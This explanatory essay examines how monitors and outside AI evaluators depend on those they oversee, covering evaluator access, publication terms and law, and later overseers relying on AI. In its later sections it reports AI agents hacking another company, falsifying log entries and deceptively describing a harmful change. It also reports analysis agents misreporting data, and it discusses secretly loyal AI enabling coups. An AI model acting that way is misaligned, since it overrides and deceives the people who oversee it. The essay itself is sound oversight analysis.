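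An endless chain of checkers need not add much work. If inspectors make 1,000 checks, a monitor repeats 100 of them, someone else repeats 10 of those, and so on, the repeats add only about 11 per cent to the original number of checks, however long the chain. The tiny samples near the end are a bigger problem, since ten repeated checks will seldom reveal a monitor who cheats occasionally.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers a way to check a monitor without adding another monitor. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So she sometimes secretly removes money herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other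 nights only if he doesn't.

The same method can give an inspector a reason to read test files. Suppose that reading a file takes effort he values at £100, and the ministry has planted a fault in one test file in ten. Following Rahman's formula, the ministry pays him £111 for correctly passing a sound file and £1,000 for correctly rejecting a faulty one. He earns an average of about £100 per file if he passes every file unread, and the same if he rejects every file. If he reads them all, he earns about £200 per file, less £100 for his effort. He is therefore equally well off whether or not he reads them, and raising both payments slightly makes reading the best choice.

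If the test files are mixed with real ones, the payments have to be larger, because the inspector must read many files to be sure of reading the test files. But the ministry doesn't need a second monitor to watch him read, just as Ann doesn't need anyone to watch Bob.

Bob, the monitor, might still find shortcuts. Rahman argues that if nobody could detect a shortcut from the results, it must catch the same problems as proper monitoring, so the employer can allow it. Bob might then take a shortcut within that shortcut, but if his options are limited in number, this cannot go on forever.

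The method depends on keeping the tests secret from the person being tested. If a waiter sees Ann take the money and tells Bob, Bob can collect his wages without counting. Similarly, if the ministry asked the plant's engineers to submit a faulty request as a test, they could warn the inspector, whose goodwill they value. The ministry should therefore prepare its tests without them where it can.

Brazil used more ordinary safeguards to protect its auditors from corruption. According to Avis and colleagues, the comptroller's office recruits auditors by competitive examination and pays them well. The auditors work in teams and cannot choose which projects to examine. These practices may have made the audits more effective, though the study did not test them separately.

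### Several monitors with different paymasters

A single monitor can become as dependent as the inspectorate. If the ministry appoints and pays the monitor, and the minister wants the plant to stay open, the monitor may learn to overlook problems. Adding a second monitor who answers to Parliament and a third paid by an insurer would make it harder for the minister to influence all of them. Outside groups with a right to see the files could also do some of the monitoring.

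Monitors with different interests may also notice different things. Olken ran a second experiment in the same villages, inviting hundreds of households to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. The invitations had little effect on the total amount missing but reduced the share of wages that went missing. Villagers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay, whereas anyone who exposed the theft of gravel would have shared the benefit with the whole village.

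Adding monitors gives less protection than it seems to if they all rely on the same source of information. Suppose a plant supplies all the data its monitors use, and 20 per cent of faults do not appear in that data. If each monitor independently misses 30 per cent of the visible faults, adding monitors will catch more of those, but the monitors will still miss at least 20 per cent of all faults.

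| Number of monitors | Faults missed if all are visible in the data | Faults missed if the data hide 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 3% | 22% |

A hundred monitors would not reduce the last column below 20 per cent unless at least one had its own instruments. Each monitor may also work less carefully if it assumes the others will catch what it misses.

### Refusing for show

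Monitoring can distort an inspectorate's decisions. If the ministry worries about a low number of refusals, inspectors can turn down a few harmless requests and keep approving the dangerous ones. They lose little by doing so, especially if the plant can correct a spelling mistake and apply again the next day.

Medicine has a similar problem. Akin and Heumann (2026) describe how American transplant centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold faced a rigorous review and could lose their contract with Medicare, the public health insurance programme. A centre close to the threshold could protect itself by turning away its sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise warn that surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing very ill patients.

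Better measurement does not always help. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) shows that people may shirk more when their employer knows more about them, if penalties begin only above a certain level of shirking. Suppose inspectors must physically check 80 per cent of valves, and the ministry estimates the share checked from a rough sample. A cautious inspector might check 90 per cent in case the sample understates his work. If the ministry instead counts every valve he checks, he can safely stop at 80 per cent.

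The ministry can discourage refusals made for show by including sound requests among its test cases. An inspectorate that rejects requests indiscriminately would then do badly, but one that adds only a few false refusals could easily escape notice. To raise its total from two refusals to five, it needs to reject only three of about 48 other requests. At that rate, it would reject about one of 20 sound test cases on average, which could be an honest mistake.

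Reading the refusals themselves is more reliable. There are only five, so a second team could examine them all in a few days and judge whether the danger was real in each case. It could then spend the rest of its time on a random sample of the 45 approvals, where the inspectors' more serious mistakes are likely to be.

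## Who AI evaluators depend on

Companies that build advanced AI have begun to let outside evaluators examine their systems, sometimes from desks inside the company. These evaluators oversee the company but, unlike the plant's inspectors, have no veto. They can test a model, warn the company and publish what they find. Unless a law or contract gives them more power, the company decides whether to release the model.

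Evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others check for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. The company may respond to a bad result by adding safeguards, disclosing the problem or postponing a release.

How much evaluators can do alone depends on when they test. Once a model is public, they can often study it without its developer's help. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI, lists two Chinese models it evaluated with no company involvement, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Before release, when a warning could do the most good, evaluators need the developer's permission. OpenAI has allowed some pre-release testing since GPT-4,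 according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, but it chooses whom to invite.

### Pledges and contract talks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked the software company Hugging Face. That September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would also expand outsiders' access, and he promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

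Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives companies time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but harder to justify for a finding about how a company makes its decisions, which an attacker couldn't use.

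The companies' negotiators seem to have been less generous than their chief executives. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One person said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

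Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports.

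A new evaluator may well misunderstand how a company's models work, but the company can help it correct mistakes by commenting on its report, without having a right to approve it. A newcomer also has more reason than an established evaluator to please the company, because it hopes to come back on better terms. Under Anthropic's policy, the evaluators in the weakest position would have the least control over their reports.

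### Who chooses the evaluator

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and according to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence critical.

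A large consultancy has some advantages as an overseer, since it could easily absorb the loss of the evaluation fee. But if it expects to earn much more from selling Anthropic's tools, a harsh report would put that income at risk, much as a harsh audit of Enron would have endangered its auditor's consulting fees. Nobody has shown that this affected Faculty's work. Anthropic announced the choice before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see and how it would report, so there was little to judge it by.

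OpenAI named its own choices on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study whether AI models behave as their developers intend, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model.

| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six staff for four months |
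| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, with a second assessment under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

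The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good picks but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator can answer its assigned question honestly and still miss a problem elsewhere, so whoever sets the question has a good deal of influence over the answer.

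### Access

OpenAI said in its announcement that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among them. An outsider could learn far less from the public version of ChatGPT. Apollo can query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so it could find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

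The terms still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

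In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models. The assessment it agreed to covers only one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote to its announcement. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The rule is good but difficult to enforce, because if OpenAI describes a file as a security risk, Apollo would usually have to see the file to know whether that was the real reason.

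By early December Apollo was complaining publicly. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), its head of research, Alex Meinke, says that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The complaint is evidence that OpenAI controls the access, but also evidence against the idea that Apollo has become too dependent to object.

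Evaluators also depend on AI companies for time with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. It cut back its plans and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reported that SecureBio published the agreed and actual times itself, as the standard encourages evaluators to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the work is so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

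### Staff and interviewees

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet outsiders who will read its source code, but OpenAI could also use this power to reject a researcher who had embarrassed it. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

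OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objects that employees are the ones who tell an evaluator what it is missing. She also points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no agreed standards for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

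The choice of interviewees can determine whether evaluators meet anyone who knows about a problem. Suppose 200 employees worked on a training run, and 10 of them know about a problem that does not appear in its records. If evaluators interview 20 employees chosen at random, they have a 66 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If the company chooses all 20 and leaves those 10 out, the evaluators have no chance. The company may do this innocently, by choosing the people who know most about the agreed topic. If the company chose half of the 20 and the evaluators drew the other half at random from all 200 employees, the chance would be at least 41 per cent.

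Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken claims by employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Publication

Some contracts between AI companies and evaluators bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in AI evaluation because the details a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model, can be the ones an outsider needs to judge the model's risks.

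METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, accepted strict terms when they reviewed OpenAI's agent-monitoring system between July and August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently reveal what kind of redactions OpenAI had made, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

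The November terms are better in this respect. Apollo can describe the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency", and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the deal. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers can then tell that something is missing and allow for it, although they won't know what it is.

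Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in one of them, it could warn OpenAI and give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but it could not warn the public. The committee is more independent of OpenAI's managers than OpenAI's staff are, but it is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

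There is some direct evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside reviewers influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted their August 2026 review of the Hugging Face incident. They stood by its findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their concern was partly for the public interest, because a report that discouraged companies from allowing outside review could make the next incident harder to investigate. A captured evaluator could give the same reason for softening a report, but METR and Redwood made it easier to tell the difference by disclosing the pressure themselves.

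### Money and future jobs

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it has accepted free access to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and bill usage. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work on unreleased models and the free computing power it receives encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

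Donated tokens and access to unreleased models create different degrees of dependence. METR could buy tokens if a donor gave it the money, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, tokens may be the larger resource and access the more critical one. An evaluator could take no money from AI companies and still depend on them for the models it studies.

Similarly, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. Evaluators who turn down company money have to find donors, whose support is unpredictable and too small for the work needed, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

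Future rewards could also influence evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie mention assessors who later join a company they evaluated, and former employees who still own shares they cannot yet sell. A researcher whose savings are in OpenAI shares could lose money by publishing an alarming report about it, even if she never wants to work there again. Disclosing the shares would let readers judge the conflict but would not remove her financial stake.

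According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong incentive to please the potential buyer. The reported refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners had other priorities, at least at that price.

OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments include disclosures of conflicts and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the company she evaluated weakens the link between a lenient report and a job offer. The patent examiners' leniency towards future employers suggests that this is worth doing. But if the period applies to joining a competitor, it protects the company's secrets and leaves her with fewer places to work.

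### One company at a time

The companies have discussed protecting their secrets more strictly by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to one of Reuters' sources. The source also mentioned having the companies' employees observe evaluators at work.

The worry behind it is reasonable, because an evaluator who read OpenAI's training code on Monday and advised on Anthropic's on Tuesday would find it hard to forget what he had learned. He could give away a valuable method without meaning to, by asking an unusually well-informed question.

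But an evaluator that can work with only one company has no other company to evaluate if that one ends the relationship. Suppose an evaluation group has 12 staff and places four at each of three companies. One company dislikes a draft report and withdraws the group's access. The effect on the group depends on whether the rule applies to individuals or to whole organisations.

| Rule | Staff at work before the dispute | Staff still at work after it |
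|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12, at three companies | 8 |
| Each person may work at only one company | 12, at three companies | 8 |
| Each organisation may work at only one company | 12, at one company | 0 |

By Emerson's reasoning, the third rule gives the company far more power over the evaluator, even if nobody intends it to. The second rule protects secrets almost as well, because the people who know one company's methods don't evaluate its rivals. Colleagues might still share what they know with each other, so the evaluator would need separate teams and files.

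An evaluator limited to one company also has no other company to compare it with. If a company says that sharing a certain record is technically infeasible, an evaluator that has received the same kind of record from another company will know that sharing it is feasible.

The rule could conceivably strengthen evaluators instead. If six companies each needed their own credible evaluator and only five existed, the companies would have to compete for them. But this would happen only if credible evaluators were scarce and companies couldn't do without one. At present, a company can hire a consultancy or offer a newcomer its first contract.

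Evaluators have tried to improve their position by acting together, which is another of Emerson's ways to restore balance. In September they published a letter setting minimum conditions for their work, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it. The letter will help most if evaluators turn down contracts that don't meet these conditions and companies cannot easily find other evaluators who will accept them.

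### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to help them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three fired employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns, called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

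The researchers give a different account. In posts quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies doing so.

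The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have to dismiss someone who shares secrets without permission, and it may be unable to explain the dismissal without revealing more secrets. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations with evaluators could also cite confidentiality. An independent reviewer who could read the relevant messages and the policy might be able to tell which account is correct.

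Whoever is right, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. An employee who reads that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over his communications with METR, but doesn't know which message was the problem, will probably share less than OpenAI would allow. Evaluators would then learn less even if their formal access stayed the same. A written rule on what employees may tell an embedded assessor would reduce the damage, because employees would know what they could share freely.

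### What each remedy would change

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. In 2025, a contribution of 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. The fund would rotate assessors who work with a single company, and a protected channel would let them report interference.

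The proposal would pay assessors from a common fund and have someone other than the company choose them. The fund would change little for METR or Transluce, which take no fees from the companies for this work. Taking the choice away from companies could have a large effect, because they could no longer respond to a harsh report by inviting a more lenient evaluator next time.

| Remedy | What the company would no longer control | What it could still control |
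|---|---|---|
| Pay from a common fund | The evaluator's fee | Choice of evaluator, access, publication |
| Assignment by a third party | Choice of evaluator | Access, publication |
| A legal right of access | Which models, records and staff evaluators see | Choice of evaluator, fee |
| A register of approved auditors | Whether to hire someone unqualified | Choice among those on the register, fee, access |
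| Compulsory audits | Whether to have an evaluator at all | Anything the law leaves to the contract |

A legal right of access seems the most valuable of these remedies for today's evaluators, because access is what they lack most and they cannot buy it. It would also make the other remedies work better. For example, if a fund assigned METR to an unwilling company, the company could refuse METR access if no such right existed.

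Compulsory audits and registers can be insufficient on their own, as they were in Gujarat when factories chose and paid their own auditors. A law on AI audits could repeat that mistake if it let companies replace an auditor after every bad report.

Lawmakers could go further and forbid companies to release a model until an evaluator approves it. That would give evaluators the legal power an effective veto requires, but it would also make a lenient evaluator far more valuable to the company. If the company still chose the evaluator and controlled what it saw, the evaluator might rarely reject a model, even though its approval would look like protection to the public.

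### The law so far

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. At that time, no law required outside evaluation of advanced AI, according to NPR.

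Illinois SB 315 would make audits compulsory from 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required testing by a federal programme, but it had not become law at the time of NPR's report.

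A state can also investigate a company without its permission. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not show a visiting evaluator. But courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong.

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right of access. Its AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice sets out situations that call for independent assessment. The Act also allows the European Commission to demand access to a powerful model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Those experts would depend on the Commission for access rather than on the company. Since August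 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access.

Companies can try to influence such laws as well as the evaluators. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the ways industry influences AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. They also describe how drafters of the European code, working with industry, weakened it at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional.

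The count does not measure how often companies succeed. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and say it does not try to quantify how much capture occurs. Few of the instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, since a company can lobby hard for a weaker rule and lose. The news articles are more useful as a catalogue of methods to look out for.

The paper's discussion of research is the part most relevant to evaluators. AI companies control much of the data, computing power and expertise that independent researchers need, and they sponsor leading conferences on the harms of AI, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which published this paper in 2026. Sponsorship evidently did not stop the conference from accepting a hostile study, but nobody can tell from its programme how many studies researchers never started because they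 lacked the data.

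## When overseers depend on AI systems

An evaluator who gains access to an AI company may still need the company's AI to understand what they find. Courts, legislatures and regulators could end up in the same position as they begin to use AI. The August 2026 review of the Hugging Face incident is an early and well-documented case of this dependence.

### A review that relied on the company's own model

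Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, how they had reasoned and how they had worked together. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

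Three people could not have read all this. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if the average had been only one million, or roughly 750,000 English words, reading them at 250 words a minute would have taken about 65,000 hours, or about 36 working years. The reviewers therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which often managed other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers checked what they could by hand.

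The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident had run on the same model.

The reviewers report that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and that they didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look at the episode, suggested that the first had made the conduct sound worse than it was.

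Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Nothing in the report shows that the model favoured OpenAI. The model's summaries may have been too favourable to the agents, but they may also have exaggerated how capable and well organised the agents were, which would make the incident look more alarming. The reviewers say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

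OpenAI also controlled how much analysis the reviewers could do. It gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000. The model's filters against hacking interfered with the work until OpenAI supplied a version without them. At the reviewers' request, OpenAI raised their speed limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The reviewers were grateful, but a less generous company could have greatly slowed the review without withholding any documents. Using another company's model would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

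Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X. He wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents in the incident, but that this did not make them good at overseeing those agents. He thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than better models can reduce it. He also expects future cases to be harder because later models may not reason in ordinary language, as these agents did.

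That is one experienced investigator's judgement, not a measurement. Part of the difficulty came from the records. On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They learned some of the most important facts on the third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much fuller set, and a better model would not have found those facts in transcripts they did not have.

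### Why AI might deepen dependence

The reviewers' problem was that they needed something from OpenAI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite concern, that governments could stop needing their citizens. It argues that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. Citizens vote, but they also pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and its profits provided most of the tax revenue, other governments could end up in a similar position.

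By Emerson's reasoning, citizens' power over a government equals the government's dependence on them, so their power would shrink as that dependence fell, even if everyone kept the right to vote. Anyone trying to check the government would also need more help. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-made decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. An oversight body could then lose power both because the party it oversees would need it less and because it would rely more on that party.

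Skills may start to disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in abilities that they think AI will soon take over. An inspectorate that expects software to interpret pressure data in three years may decide not to replace the metallurgist who retires this year. If the software arrives late or works badly, the inspectorate will lack both a metallurgist and a working substitute.

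They also doubt that institutions will keep one another in check. If people lose their wages to AI, the state could support them by taxing the companies that profit. This would protect their income, but it would also make them dependent on a state that has less reason than before to listen to them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to leaders who want to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. The orders could not go ahead without them, though no statute gave them a veto. A leader with AI systems trained to obey him alone would not need the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

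*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that the head of an AI company could have its systems trained to be secretly loyal to him, and that those systems could build the same loyalty into the next generation. If the company were far ahead of its rivals, only its own AI might be good enough to audit its models, and the auditing systems might share the hidden loyalty. This scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design. So far, researchers have built models with hidden goals only as demonstrations.

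Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face reviewers, argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors will need AI to detect it, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. That is manageable as long as several companies sell models of similar quality. If one company pulled far ahead, she writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

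People might also fail to notice the change in time to stop it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar said that events may move too quickly for people to follow, or powerful groups may deliberately confuse them. A legislature needs information to use its veto effectively, so its legal powers are of little use if it no longer understands what is happening.

### When several checks share one weakness

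Governments usually guard against the failure of one check by having several. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why this may not be enough. A central bank publishes its reasoning and answers questions from legislators, and the government can replace its leaders when their terms end. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question it closely, and if their questioning is lax, the government can still appoint someone new. But each of these checks works only if somebody outside the bank can judge how well it is doing. If nobody could, all three would weaken together, much as monitors who rely on the same data all miss whatever it leaves out.

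Rost's main case is a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government, whose reasoning people cannot follow even when they can see all of it. But checks could come to share a weakness much sooner and for a more ordinary reason. If a regulator's analysts, a court's clerks and a parliamentary committee all used a company's own model to read its records, all of them could miss the same mistake in the model.

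Even an unsophisticated tool can be hard to check. Rost also discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The developer kept its method secret, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not compel it to disclose the details. The court let judges keep using the tool but required warnings about its limits and did not allow the score to determine a sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

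COMPAS is a simple statistical model that outside experts could have understood if they had been able to see it. Trade secrecy prevented this, and a government could deal with that problem by refusing to buy any sentencing tool whose method the courts cannot examine. But no purchasing rule would help if people could not follow an AI system's reasoning at all.

### Resistance, and better tools for overseers

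Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual decline, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. He thinks they include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose from a technology often organise against it, as English textile workers did in 1811 and American screenwriters did in 2023. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere.

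This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence without resisting. It is less reassuring about oversight bodies, because people have to notice a loss before they can resist it. The public won't see inspectors forget how to test a valve the way weavers saw the machines that threatened their jobs. Two of Jedlička's other points fit the dependence view quite well. He expects some groups to depend on AI for their living and to defend its expansion, and he describes how early choices of technology can become hard to reverse.

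The better reply is that AI could give weak overseers expertise they have never had. A model that can interpret the control system's manuals and raw data could help the plant inspectorate as much as hiring a control engineer would, so the inspectors would depend much less on the plant's own engineers. They would depend more on the software company, but that company has no stake in whether the reactor restarts.

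Most overseers do not regulate AI companies, so AI may well be a substitute for help from the party they oversee. The danger to independence is greatest for overseers that have to check the company that supplies their AI, or that get their AI through another branch of government they are supposed to check.

The second danger is one reason Forethought's policy paper calls for Congress and the courts to have good AI systems of their own. It suggests training for lawmakers and judges, custom tools, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. It also recommends giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit the use of AI in national security. The paper mentions an executive order that gives at least some parts of the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If Congress's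 auditors are not among the early users, they could spend up to a month checking officials who have better tools.

The same paper argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search. It proposes logging everything agencies do with AI and having software alert oversight bodies to suspicious behaviour.

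The Hugging Face review gives this argument some support. Three people reconstructed the reasoning of hundreds of agents in six days, which nobody could have done with hundreds of human suspects. But the reviewers estimated that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. Those they found were small and easy to spot, and the reviewers thought larger ones unlikely but could not rule them out. An oversight body that relies on logs therefore needs to keep them where the systems it audits cannot change them.

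### Does using AI erode skill?

If AI makes an overseer more capable but leaves its staff less able to work without it, the gain lasts only as long as the overseer has access to it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

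| Examinations without AI | Number of patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so a good examiner should find them. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

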